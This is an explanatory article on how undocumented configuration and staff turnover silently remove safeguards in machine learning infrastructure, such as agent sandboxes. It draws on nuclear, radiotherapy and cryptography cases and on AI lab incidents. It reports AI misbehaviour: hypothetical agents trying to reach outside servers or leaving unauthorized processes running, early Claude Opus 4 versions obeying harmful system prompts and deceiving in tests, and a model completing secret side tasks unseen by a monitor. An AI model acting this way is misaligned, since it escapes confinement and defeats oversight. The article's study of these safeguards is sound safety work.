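# Undocumented safety-critical configuration and staff turnover in machine learning infrastructure

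## What unrecorded safety-critical configuration is

Unrecorded safety-critical configuration means computer system settings that prevent harm, but that nobody has documented as doing so. AI laboratories depend on thousands of settings across the machines that train, test and run their models. Engineers chose most of them for speed, cost or convenience, but a few also happen to keep a model away from something it could damage. If the people who know which settings do this leave, or if nobody ever knew, the next engineer has no reason to treat them more carefully than the rest.

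In a hypothetical case, a laboratory builds a cluster, a group of linked computers, to measure how fast its models run. The job reads files from local disks and downloads nothing, so the engineer who sets up the network never adds a route to the internet. Eighteen months later, the speed tests have moved elsewhere, and another team takes over the idle machines to test AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. One agent tries to contact an outside server and the connection fails. Nobody investigates, because agents' commands often fail. The missing route now confines the agents, and no file in the laboratory mentions it.

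*Configuration* means the settings that determine how a system runs, such as network routes, permissions, data lists and feature switches, as distinct from its program logic. Missing entries count, since a routing table with no path to the outside limits the cluster as much as an explicit block would. A *safeguard* is anything in a system that prevents or limits harm, whether or not anyone put it there for that purpose. The missing route therefore became a safeguard when the agents arrived, even though nobody had changed it. It is an *unrecorded safeguard* because nobody wrote down its protective role anywhere that a later maintainer would look. Even if a tester once remarked in a chat channel that it was lucky the machines were offline, that does not help an engineer who opens the network files two years later.

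"No test machine can reach the internet" is an *invariant*, a statement about a system that must stay true whenever the system changes. In the example it is true and the agents' confinement depends on it, but nobody has ever stated it. The cluster's one-page description still calls it a speed-testing machine. This is *drift*, a growing difference between how people describe or intend a system and how it runs. The route to the internet could then appear during a *handover*, the transfer of responsibility for a system from one person or team to another. It could also appear during *refactoring*, which means reorganising code or infrastructure without intending to change what it does. An engineer making all the laboratory's clusters alike would routinely add the route.

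One proposed remedy is *declarative infrastructure*, in which the laboratory would describe the desired state of its machines, networks and permissions in files, and software would bring that state about. A new route would then at least show up as a new line in a file. *Policy as code* would add a machine-readable rule, such as "no internet route on test machines", which software checks before or after each change. A *decision record* is a short dated note of a technical decision, its reasons and its expected consequences. In this case, an accurate record would have said that the speed tests needed no downloads, which would have been of little use to the team with the agents. A *hazard analysis* starts from possible harms, such as an agent attacking somebody else's server, and works back to the conditions that must hold to prevent them, which here include the absence of an internet route.

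### Whether anyone chose it, and whether anyone recorded it

Two questions can be put to any safeguard: did someone choose it as a safeguard, and did someone record what it is for?

The small open-source tool tsk-ai runs agents inside containers, which are sealed-off compartments of a computer. Like the cluster, these containers have no route to external networks, but tsk-ai's developers left it out on purpose and documented their reasons. The isolation doesn't depend on firewall rules, so nobody can break it by getting one wrong. Even a process with full administrator rights inside the container cannot create the route. If something breaks, the agents end up with no connection rather than an open one. A user can switch the protection off only with an option whose name contains the words "no network isolation".

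Someone can also choose a safeguard without recording why. Suppose a researcher preparing a training run deletes forty websites about growing pathogens from the list of data sources because she doesn't want the model to learn from them. If she leaves no explanation, a colleague who compares the list with last year's version will see forty missing entries and may well assume that a download failed. The researcher could easily explain the deletions, but her colleagues can only count on asking her while she still works there.

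A well-known example of the reverse case, recorded but never chosen, is the *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that many current models produce before an answer or action. The practice spread because it makes models better at hard problems. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, pointed out that it also helps overseers, because models that exploit a flaw in their training tasks or sabotage something have often written as much in their reasoning. On sufficiently hard tasks the text serves as the model's working memory, so the model cannot easily do without it. But this readability may depend on how laboratories train models today. The paper lists developments that could end it, including training that shapes the reasoning text directly and new designs that reason without words. It recommends that developers measure readability and consider it when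 they decide how to train. In October 2026, *Monitorability Is Trainable* reported that newer models' growing ability to manage without written reasoning was already casting doubt on the method's future, and that training for readable reasoning may preserve it. A laboratory that trains for this is deliberately keeping a safeguard that began as a by-product, which it could hardly have done before someone noticed the by-product and recorded it.

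Nobody chose or recorded the missing route, and that combination is the hardest to protect. A successor can at least ask the researcher about the forty websites. The engineer who built the cluster never knew about the agents, so even if someone tracks her down, she can only report that the job needed no downloads.

### The machinery around a model

A model is first produced by a *training run*, in which a program adjusts billions of numbers, often for weeks on thousands of chips, as it reads material from the sources on a *data list*. Leaving a source off the list can be a safeguard. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a *reward function* (code or another model) scores its output, and training strengthens whatever scored well. An engineer might give zero to every attempt that runs past an hour purely to save computing time, but this would also discourage the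 model from long unsupervised activity.

Laboratories test what an agent can do inside a *sandbox*, an environment meant to confine a program or AI model, usually by limiting its network and file access. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, publishes evaluation software called Inspect, whose standard tools for running shell commands, running Python code and editing text all require a sandbox. When the Institute described its sandboxing toolkit, it said its main concern at the time was that agents might accidentally damage infrastructure, although it was already running some evaluations that deliberately test whether an agent can escape. The same limit may both protect shared machines from accidental damage and contain an agent that is trying to escape, and the notes may well mention only the first purpose.

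Agents that write software need libraries, and access to the *package server* that supplies them is a common reason for opening an otherwise closed sandbox. Microsoft's documentation for one sandbox tool recommends instead going online to install what the job needs, then cutting the connection. Harbor's *Network Policy*, part of the documentation for a framework for agent tasks, describes a choice of full access, no access, or a list of permitted hosts, and its sample list includes the public index of Python packages. Once a package server is on such a list, it is part of the sandbox's boundary, and its settings affect the agent's confinement even if a different team maintains them.

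*Monitoring* software records what runs and agents do and raises alarms. *Serving code* passes users' requests to the finished model and returns its answers, often through filters. Both contain many numbers that someone typed in, such as how long to keep logs or how many requests one account may send per minute.

Options that nobody sets are also configuration, because the same omission in a task description can leave an agent with internet access on one provider and without it on another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spells out the network rules of its evaluation system for one provider, where a task with no network setting gets no internet access unless a neighbouring component grants it. For other providers, METR tells users to verify the isolation before they rely on it. Sandboxes from the cloud company Novita AI have internet access by default.

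### Why machine learning systems collect such settings

The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor of *technical debt* in 1992 to describe the extra work that moving quickly in software creates later. In 2015 Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google argued in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that machine learning systems build up this debt unusually easily. They estimated that a mature system might be at most 5% machine learning code and at least 95% "glue code", which moves data into and out of general-purpose packages. They also described *configuration debt*. In a mature system under active development, lines of configuration can far outnumber lines of ordinary code, yet researchers and engineers may treat configuration as an afterthought and see little point in testing it.

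"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" gives mundane examples. The logs for one input were wrong from 14 to 17 September. Another input is unavailable in the live system, so two substitutes must be used instead. A third requires extra memory. Somebody presumably learned each of these facts by running into a problem, but a configuration line only has to contain the resulting setting, such as a date range, a substitute's name or a larger number. The reason for the setting may be recorded elsewhere or not at all.

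In the same paper, Sculley and colleagues give a second cause, which they summarize as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Inputs, learning settings and data selection all interact, so the person who sets one value cannot list all of its effects, some of which may be protective. A team also cannot easily write tests for everything that must stay true because, as they note, testable invariants are not always obvious in a system expected to adapt over time.

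They proposed six principles for a good configuration system. An engineer should be able to:

- specify a new configuration as a small change from an old one;
- avoid manual errors and omissions easily;
- see the difference between two models' configurations;
- check basic facts about a configuration automatically;
- detect unused or redundant settings;
- put every configuration through code review and into a repository.

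This advice is sound and would prevent many ordinary mistakes. But none of the six recommendations includes recording the reason for a setting, and following the fifth can lead someone to remove a safeguard. For example, an explicit block on internet traffic looks redundant on a cluster that never downloads anything, but it matters once agents run there.

In *Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning*, Arpteg, Brinne and colleagues (2018) drew on seven industrial projects and made the same complaint, that configuration often gets less quality control than code. They listed what a team may need to version to repeat an experiment: hardware, platform, source code, configuration, training data and the state of the model. A laboratory could version all of these and still have no record that a missing internet route confines its agents, because the missing route seldom affects an experiment's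 result.

Both papers predate the agents of the running example. Sculley and colleagues had in mind decisions about whether to mark an email as spam or show an advertisement, and a spam filter does not try to connect to other machines. Laboratories reuse expensive hardware, so a limit that was unimportant when a machine ran speed tests can now matter a great deal when the same machine runs a model that issues its own commands.

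### How often studies have found configuration debt

Bogner, Verdecchia and Gerostathopoulos (2021) made the first broad survey of this research in *Characterizing Technical Debt and Antipatterns in AI-Based Systems*. They searched titles in mid-2020, kept five papers out of 90, and followed citations in both directions until they had 21. Configuration debt, one of four types of debt they judged new to AI systems, appeared in eight of the 21. Typical instances were huge, undocumented, unversioned or untested configuration files. Infrastructure debt appeared in 12 papers, documentation debt in six, and process debt in one.

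In July 2026, Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues published a larger review, *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*. They retrieved 1,351 records from four databases, read the 239 papers that passed screening in full, and kept 60. Two of the researchers independently labelled every passage that described something like a debt, and the team merged the resulting 101 labels into 31 types. Configuration debt appeared in 12 of the 60 papers (20%). Process and infrastructure debt, meaning outdated or manual routines for deploying and running systems, appeared in three (5%). Data debt was the most common type, appearing in 27.

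These figures count papers that discuss a problem and do not directly measure how many systems have it. The fall from eight in 21 to 12 in 60 does not show that configuration has improved, because the two teams searched for papers and defined their categories differently. "Configuration" in this literature also refers mostly to learning settings and input features, and less often to network routes and permissions.

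Tukur and colleagues link debts to six safety concerns and 12 security concerns. They list configuration debt under security, as a cause of weak access control and of flaws that hide in complex systems, but under none of the safety concerns. They list process and infrastructure debt under neither heading. Configuration debt is probably missing from the safety list because all six concerns (explainability, robustness, transparency, bias, adversarial attacks and unfamiliar inputs) relate to the quality of a model's output or the means of understanding and trusting it. The list does not include confining a model that acts, so a safeguard such as a missing internet route has no place in the scheme. Other research may have the same gap. *Faster Code, Deeper Debt?* (2026), which surveys debt in software written with the help of language models, observes that most studies still concentrate on classical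 types of debt or on matters such as model versioning.

*Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif, 2026) counted the shortcuts that developers admit to in code comments across 477 public repositories, 159 of them built around large language models. In the language-model group, 30% of this admitted debt was in deployment and monitoring and 23% in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, compared with 8% in evaluation and 4% in alignment, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour. Developers rarely removed the first admitted shortcut in a file; they had done so in 4.2% of cases. Selvanayagam and colleagues conclude that debt in evaluation and alignment is generally less critical. That ranking is doubtful for a laboratory that runs agents, because its sandboxes are part of evaluation. This kind of count would also miss the running example,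 because the engineer who left out the route had taken no shortcut to admit to.

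## How handover, refactoring and cleanup remove a safeguard

An engineer can remove an unrecorded safeguard while doing work that any reviewer would approve. Three older cases, from nuclear weapons, radiotherapy and cryptography, show in detail how this happens. None involves AI, but in each case investigators established exactly what went wrong and published their findings.

### Handover: the Fogbank impurity

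Fogbank is the codename of a classified material in some American nuclear warheads, including the W76 used on Trident submarine missiles. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee stopped making Fogbank after it finished the last W76 in 1989, and the government later dismantled the production line. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, set out to refurbish the W76 and needed Fogbank again. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit for the US Congress, reports that the agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left.

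The agency ranked Fogbank among the highest risks of the programme. It planned to build a new factory early, practise in a small surviving pilot plant, and look for a substitute material. It dropped the substitute at first, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident that it could do so again. The agency had warned in its own review of an earlier warhead programme that this assumption is often wrong. The factory then opened about a year late, which halved the time for relearning the process.

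In March 2007 the agency found problems in the final batches. The Los Alamos laboratory, which had designed the W76, explained the cause two years later in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal*. Most of the original staff were no longer available, so the team had reconstructed the process from historical records. But modern cleaning methods removed a chemical that the old methods had left in one of the raw materials. That chemical used to react during production and leave an impurity that Fogbank needed to form the right internal structure. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes...* reports that the engineers had to revise the process until the new Fogbank was as impure as the old.

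The original makers had not known this either. They had set only a maximum for the chemical and for the impurity, so a batch with neither met the specification. In configuration terms, the process depended on an invariant that the impurity stay between two levels, but the specification recorded only the upper limit. The plant now adds the chemical in a separate step and checks the amount.

According to GAO, the production problems caused a year's delay and cost $69 million. Only $22 million of this was spent on solving them. Another $23 million was spent on developing a substitute after all, and $24 million on keeping the warhead assembly plant on standby.

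The agency rejected part of GAO's account. In a Q&A that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reprinted as *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it denied losing the recipe or the knowledge of how to make the material. It described the trouble as normal for any new production line, but granted that retirements had complicated the work. This dispute is less important than it looks. Even with the complete recipe, the agency could have made bad Fogbank, because nobody had ever written in it that the impurity was essential.

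A retired chemist could not have supplied that fact either. Popular versions of the story tend to miss this. A 2016 Microsoft column for programmers, for example, mentions the lost or incomplete documents and then calls the absence of the 1980s staff "worse still". Someone who had run the old line might have noticed sooner that the new raw material behaved differently, but that is a guess. It is more certain that a successor who follows the written process faithfully, with better equipment, can remove something that the old equipment had supplied by accident.

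The impurity made a weapon work as designed, but it was not a safeguard against harm. The engineers also discovered it was missing, because the product failed its tests. A laboratory that gives its idle speed-testing cluster a route to the internet gets no such warning, because every job on the cluster will run at least as well as before.

### Redesign: the Therac-25 interlocks

People sometimes redesign a whole machine much as they refactor code. The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that the Canadian state company AECL sold from late 1982. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) pieced together its history from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files.

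The Therac-25's predecessor, the Therac-20, was essentially an older machine with a computer added for convenience. It had independent circuits that monitored the electron beam, and mechanical *interlocks*, which stop a machine from running when something is out of place. For the Therac-25, AECL moved much of this work into software and decided not to duplicate all of the hardware. The programmers also reused routines from the earlier machines. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses.

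The fault behind two of the accidents, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, is the one that matters here. The machine could treat patients either with electrons or with X-rays. To produce X-rays it fired a far stronger electron beam at a metal target, and a turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each kind of treatment. The strength of the beam and the position of the turntable therefore had to match. The overdose came about in these steps:

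1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, moved down to the command line, then went back up and changed the entry to "e" for electrons.
2. One routine had already read the "x" and begun to set the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds. It looked for corrections only during the first part of that time, so it missed hers.
3. A separate routine, which controlled the turntable, did pick up the correction and moved the turntable to the electron position.
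4. The program never compared the two. The screen showed the corrected prescription and the words "beam ready".

Only fast typing triggered the fault, and this operator had become fast with practice. In March 1986 she was treating a man whose prescribed dose was 180 rads. According to later simulations, he received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in under a second, on a spot about a centimetre across. He died five months later. A second patient, treated in April, died after three weeks.

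The Therac-20 contained the same error. After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, looked for it on the Therac-20 that the centre used for teaching. At first he could not reproduce it. Then he noticed that whenever a new class of students started on the machine, its fuses and breakers tripped up to three times a week, then stopped tripping for months. Beginners made many typing mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways, and certain sequences of corrections triggered the error. Each time, the protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so no patient was in danger.

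Fuses had blown like this ever since the centre acquired the machine. Anyone who had traced a blown fuse back to the program would have learned that the software could set up an unsafe beam and that only the hardware was preventing it. But a blown fuse is easy to replace, which makes it a routine nuisance, like the agent's failed connection in the running example.

AECL knew that the interlocks were safety devices, but nobody had recorded how much the old machine's safety depended on them. The old software looked safe from its injury record, and AECL reused parts of it in a machine where it had to be safe without those interlocks. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a quality of the system in which software runs, not of the software itself.

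AECL carried out a formal safety analysis in March 1983 but excluded programming errors, reasoning that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion and gave no justification. The belief that the machine could not overdose anyone later slowed the response to the accidents. After the first Tyler overdose, an AECL engineer reportedly told the hospital that an overdose was impossible.

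Restoring a safeguard was also hard. In September 1985, after an accident in Hamilton, Ontario, an independent consultant recommended a separate check on the turntable's position. The Canadian regulator asked for one in November, and the Hamilton clinic's lawyer repeated the request in January 1986. AECL did not install one then. A clinic in Vancouver had added its own interlock, which AECL called redundant. A different software fault caused the last of the six overdoses, in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987, again with the turntable in the wrong position. AECL's corrective plan, announced the next month, included a circuit that stopped the beam after a single excessive pulse. Leveson and Turner describe this circuit as, in effect, a hardware interlock that protects against a wide range of failures, whatever their cause.

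Leveson and Turner warn against blaming any accident on a single cause, and they had to infer much about AECL's methods from correspondence. For three of the six overdoses, nobody could establish which software error was responsible. The Chicago fuses are nonetheless unusually direct evidence, because they show that a bug that was deadly in one machine was harmless in another that had interlocks. Redesigns of this kind continued. In *The Therac-25: 30 Years Later* (2017), Leveson observed that software often controls the hardware backups that engineers still use.

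### Cleanup: one line in Debian's OpenSSL

A much smaller change can also remove a safeguard. OpenSSL is a library of encryption code that programs use to create secret keys. Debian, a volunteer-built version of the Linux operating system, distributes its own modified copy. In 2006 a Debian maintainer disabled two lines of that copy to silence a warning. For the next 20 months, computers running Debian or systems derived from it, such as Ubuntu, produced keys that an attacker could guess.

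A secret key is only as hard to guess as the random numbers used to generate it. OpenSSL collects unpredictable data from the computer into a pool, and one line of code mixes in each new piece. The same line also appears in the function that draws random numbers from the pool, where it mixes in the existing contents of the memory that the calling program has set aside for the output. This second use helps slightly, but OpenSSL does not need it.

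Valgrind, a tool for finding memory errors, warns when a program's behaviour depends on memory it never filled. OpenSSL triggered many such warnings, which hindered people debugging other software. In May 2006 the Debian maintainer, Kurt Roeckx, wrote to the OpenSSL developers' mailing list, quoted both lines and proposed disabling them. He said he did not know how this would affect the random number generator, and the only effect he could see was that the pool might receive less randomness. A member of the OpenSSL team replied that he favoured removing the lines if it helped with debugging. Roeckx disabled both, and the altered version entered Debian in September 2006.

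Disabling the optional line did little harm, but the other line was the only way for unpredictable data to enter the pool. Without it, almost nothing varied from one key to the next except the process number, which Linux assigns to each running program and which at the time ran from 1 to 32,767. Each combination of key type, key length and processor type therefore had only 32,767 possible keys. An attacker making ten attempts a second could try them all in under an hour.

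The usual checks missed the defect because the programs ran, the keys worked, and any single key looked as random as it should. Someone could find it only by comparing keys from many machines and noticing duplicates, or by reading the code with the right suspicion. Luciano Bello, a Debian developer, discovered it, and Debian published its security advisory on 13 May 2008. Debian told users to replace every key made by the faulty versions, because installing the corrected software did not fix keys already in use. Users also had to replace certain signing keys created on sound systems if they had used them on an affected machine, because that use could reveal the keys.

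Many server owners were slow to act. Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues scanned more than 50,000 web servers daily and found 751 with weak keys (*When Private Keys Are Public*, 2009). The scans began four days after the announcement, and 30% of the servers that were vulnerable then were still vulnerable almost six months later.

OpenSSL's programmers wrote the line deliberately, to collect randomness, whereas the Fogbank impurity was accidental. The people who understood the line best were easy to reach by email, but their knowledge still didn't reach the person who needed it. In the source code, the optional copy of the line had a comment saying that a memory-checking tool flags it, and a switch to turn it off. The essential copy had no comment, so a reader who saw both could reasonably take them for two instances of the same known nuisance.

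After the discovery, Ben Laurie, an OpenSSL developer, argued that distributors should send such changes to the original project instead of patching their own copies. Someone who knew the generator would then have seen the actual edit and the code around it. That reviewer might still have missed the problem, since one member of the team had already approved the idea.

### Masking

The Chicago fuses protected patients, but they also kept everybody from learning about the bug. This is called *masking*, when one part of a system hides the consequences of a fault in another, so nobody knows the fault is there. A workaround, meaning a patch that avoids a problem without fixing it, can mask a second fault besides the one it was written for. An engineer who later fixes the first problem will sensibly delete the workaround and expose the second.

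This happened at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, in August 2025. Its September 2025 postmortem describes three overlapping faults in the systems that serve answers to users. One sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4. Another, a misconfiguration, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third fault is the one that involved masking.

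A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word, and separate code then picks one. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers noticed that on one type of chip, Google's TPU, this code sometimes dropped the most probable token when it should have chosen it. They added a workaround. In August 2025 they traced the problem to a mismatch in arithmetic. The model calculated probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the *compiler*, which translates a program into instructions for the chip, had moved some of the steps to 32 bits for speed. Different steps could therefore identify different tokens as the most probable. The compiler option that permits this is on by default, so it takes effect unless someone changes it.

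The engineers rewrote the code to remove the mismatch and, believing they had fixed the root cause, also took out the December workaround. Answers then got worse for some users. To save time, the code used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and a compiler bug made this method return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Engineers had written the workaround for a different problem, but it had also hidden this bug for eight months.

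The compiler fault was hard to pin down because it came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic's routine evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company eventually switched to an exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

The incident made answers worse but put no user in danger, and the postmortem describes no lost protection. The same sequence of events would remove a safeguard just as easily. Suppose that agents on a test cluster keep filling a shared disk, so an engineer restarts every machine each night. The restart also ends any process that an agent has left running without permission. A year later, the laboratory buys larger disks and stops the restarts because the disks no longer fill up, which means those unauthorized processes are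 no longer ended each night.

### Hyrum's law

*Hyrum's law* holds that once a system has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviours, whatever its makers have promised. Titus Winters named it after his Google colleague Hyrum Wright, a software engineer who spent years changing code that thousands of other programs depended on and found that even a harmless-looking change would break something.

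A standard example is the order in which a program lists the contents of a hash table. The documentation typically specifies no order, but the order may stay the same for years. Programmers then write tests that compare the output line by line, and these tests fail when someone improves the table's implementation. The designers of the programming language Go deliberately varied the order so that nobody could rely on it.

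The law explains why documentation offers limited protection. A maintainer who checks a change against everything the system is supposed to do can still break something it merely happens to do. Fogbank's makers relied on impurities in their raw material that their specification did not require. The "user" in such cases can be a person, a later stage of production or a piece of reused software, and need not be aware of the dependence.

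The law is an engineer's rule of thumb, not a measured regularity, and its "every" is surely an exaggeration. It is also about large numbers of users, whereas a laboratory's test cluster may have only one team on it. Safeguards are also harder to protect than the law alone would suggest. A program's owner usually complains when a change breaks it, but if a change removes the only thing that kept an agent off the internet, the agent's task may succeed more often, and nobody has a reason to complain until something goes wrong.

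### How long an untested property lasts

A small calculation shows how minor risks add up. The numbers are an illustration, and nobody has measured them for an AI laboratory. Take a property that no test covers, such as the missing route, and suppose that each change to the system has a 0.2% chance of breaking it. It then has a 99.8% chance of surviving any one change. If the changes are independent, the chance that it survives 500 of them is

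0.998^500 ≈ 0.37, or about 37%.

On these assumptions, the property is more likely than not to be gone after 350 changes, which a busy team could make in a few months. Each engineer would be right to think that any one change was almost certainly harmless.

The result is sensitive to the rate. The chance of surviving 500 changes is about 1 in 24,000 at a rate of 2% per change, and about 90% at 0.02%. An automatic test that caught nine out of ten breaks before they took effect would also achieve the lower rate, but someone has to know about a property before writing a test for it.

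Independence means that whether one change breaks the property doesn't affect the risk from the others. Real changes share causes, because the same team makes many of them with the same knowledge and blind spots. Suppose that half of all such properties are maintained by teams that understand them and never break them, and that the other half face a risk of 0.4% per change. The average risk is still 0.2%, but the share of properties that survive 500 changes rises to about 57%. All the losses occur in teams that don't understand the properties they maintain, so the average across a laboratory is a poor guide to the risk for any one system.

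The calculation also gives every change the same risk, but most edits to a cluster do not affect its network, while a single migration may rewrite the whole network configuration. If 499 changes carry no risk and one is certain to remove the property, the average risk is still 0.2%, but the property has no chance of surviving all 500. Counting changes can therefore mislead, and a reviewer with limited time would do better to focus on the few that replace whole files or move a system to new owners.

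The risk can also change over time. If an engineer who understands the missing route guards it through the first 200 changes and then leaves, and each of the remaining 300 changes carries the 0.2% risk, the chance that the route stays missing throughout is about 55%. The formula cannot show whether real departures raise the risk in this way, which would require studies of staff turnover.

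## Safeguards that failed or went missing at AI laboratories

Six public accounts from AI laboratories give enough detail to identify the property people relied on, what someone changed or never set, and how the fault was discovered. The earliest concerns an overnight experiment in 2019, and the latest concerns a break-in at another company in July 2026.

### A reversed sign at OpenAI

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) describes how OpenAI trained its language model GPT-2 to continue stories in a cheerful tone. Paid labellers read a passage with four possible continuations and chose the most "positive and happy" one. A second model learned from these choices to predict how people would rate a text, and OpenAI used the predicted rating as the reward for training GPT-2.

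A model that chases a predicted rating can end up writing nonsense that happens to score well. When the team trained GPT-2 without any guard against this, it produced strings like "easily easily easily!" They therefore subtracted a penalty that grows as the new model's writing moves away from the original GPT-2's. In simplified form, training maximised

r − β × KL

where r is the predicted rating, KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the new model's writing has moved from the old, and β sets how heavily the penalty counts.

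Then a refactoring introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward and also the sign of the KL penalty. The team published no formula for the bug, but their description fits a change from r − β × KL to −r − β × KL, which made training favour the lowest-rated text that still read like natural English. Without the second flip, the expression would have been −r + β × KL, which favours text that people dislike and that resembles English as little as possible, so the output would have been gibberish.

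The team had told the labellers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even when it was cheerful. This rule steered the model away from such text when the sign was correct, but reversing the sign gave explicit text the highest reward. The model soon wrote nothing else, no matter how innocent the opening.

The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They report no harm outside the experiment. According to the accompanying blog post, OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), labels typically came back about 30 minutes after the model wrote a sample. Labelers were therefore probably reading the output as it got worse, but they had no way to stop the run. The team suggested giving them one, like the cord any worker can pull to halt a Toyota assembly line.

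The requirement that good text score higher than bad text was too obvious for anyone to put in a decision record, and the refactoring broke it. A short test comparing the final scores of one well-rated and one badly rated text would probably have caught the error before training began.

### A dataset missing from Claude Opus 4's training

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The most worrying results in the model's system card, Anthropic's report on its safety tests, concern the *system prompt*, the top-level instructions that a developer gives a model before a conversation starts. Early versions of Opus 4 often complied when the system prompt contained harmful instructions. In simulated environments, they acted as a shopping assistant for illegal markets, placed orders for fentanyl and stolen identities, and searched at length for weapons-grade nuclear material. In another test,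 the system prompt contained instructions to sell sham medical products through an advice app, and the early versions followed them almost every time.

While investigating, Anthropic's staff found that they had mistakenly left out the only *fine-tuning* dataset that contained harmful system prompts. Fine-tuning is further training on selected examples, which shapes how a finished model behaves. The staff restored the dataset before release, and on the sham-medicine test the final model returned to the much lower rate of earlier Claude models. Anthropic does not think the omission was the sole cause, and fixing the behaviour took several kinds of changes to its fine-tuning.

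The system card does not say when or how the omission happened. The problem persisted across many of the versions that Anthropic tested. One of them went to Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception. Apollo found that this version readily deceived when deception was useful to it, and therefore advised against deploying the model even inside Anthropic. Anthropic believes that the obedience to harmful system prompts explains most, but not all, of Apollo's results.

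A training run with a missing dataset finishes normally and produces a capable model that behaves badly only in the situations the dataset covered, so someone has to test those situations to notice the problem. Anthropic's staff did, and then traced the behaviour to the missing data. This was their first broad assessment of this kind, and a narrower set of tests might not have revealed the gap before release.

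Anthropic mistakenly included about 150,000 public transcripts from an earlier study of AI deception in the first stage of Opus 4's training. The transcripts lacked the system prompts that explained the study's fictional setting, so an early version of the model sometimes treated the fiction as fact and referred to a poultry company that had supposedly taken part in its training. Anthropic largely removed this behaviour with extra training, and it now adds machine-readable markers to transcripts it publishes so that developers can filter them out.

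### Deprecated code in Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok, which replies to posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. Four days later xAI apologised in a statement on X and blamed an update to the code that prepares Grok's input, not the language model itself. The update was live for about 16 hours. During that time, xAI said, *deprecated* code, meaning code that developers have marked for retirement, made Grok susceptible to the posts around it, including extremist ones. The company traced the behaviour to instructions that encouraged Grok to match the tone of a post and not to worry about causing offence.

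xAI had relied on Grok's current instructions, and no others, to govern its replies. In the Debian case, a maintainer disabled a line that still mattered, whereas xAI had kept code that should no longer have had any effect. Old code is dangerous to delete and dangerous to keep for the same reason, which is that the people working on the system do not know everything it does.

People noticed the fault quickly because Grok's replies were public, and xAI switched the bot off the same day. The company then removed the old code and reorganised the system. xAI is the only source for this explanation, which leaves open why code marked for retirement could still affect a live product.

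### Chains of thought exposed to reward code

If a reward function penalizes a model for writing in its chain of thought that it plans to cheat, the model may learn to stop writing such plans, which is easier than learning not to cheat. Anthropic therefore tries to ensure that reward code never has access to the chain of thought.

In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that the invariant had been false for some time. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covers Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected customers. A technical error had given reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of its reinforcement learning *episodes* (single attempts at a task). The affected tasks were operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of problems in science, technology and mathematics. The same error had affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet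 4.6. A separate, much smaller exposure had also occurred near the end of Opus 4.6's training, so Anthropic already knew that this kind of leak could occur.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (late August 2026) attributes the leak to several misconfigurations in the software that runs the company's training environments, each of which consists of a task, its tools and its scoring code. While tracing the leak, engineers found other faults caused by "messy code accumulating over time". Anthropic had been producing environments faster than its review system could vet them, and a person had to decide on every environment that the automatic checks flagged.

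In April the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. Engineers rebuilt the software, wrote a specification that every environment must now meet, and required each repaired environment to pass a new certification. During the freeze they flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults such as broken tasks, misconfigurations and ways to earn reward by cheating. The exposed reasoning was therefore one symptom of the configuration debt that Sculley and colleagues described eleven years earlier.

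Anthropic does not know how much the leak changed Mythos Preview. It considers some effect on the model's ability to reason out of sight or keep secrets plausible. Two of its tests bear on the question:

- Replacing the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase did not reduce its performance. This suggests that, in mathematics at least, the model does not hide information in its choice of words.
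- In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, the success rate on transcripts with long reasoning was about 3.8%, up from roughly zero for earlier models. Anthropic calls this a modest but notable change in the model's control over its reasoning text.

Neither result isolates the effect of the leak, because Mythos Preview was also much more capable than its predecessors. A more capable model might control its reasoning better even if reward code had never had access to that reasoning.

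Researchers outside the company disagreed about whether the exposure mattered. Some considered it sloppy but harmless, because the scoring code for an office task only has to check whether the model produced the right document, so it would give the same score regardless of the reasoning. Others argued that the scorer is often a language model with broader instructions. Such a scorer may well lower the score if the reasoning includes a plan to take a shortcut, even when its instructions mention only the task. Anthropic acknowledges that the exposed code included *preference models*, which score answers by how good they appear, and this partly supports the second view. The company has not published the proportion of episodes that these models scored, and the size of the effect depends largely on that number.

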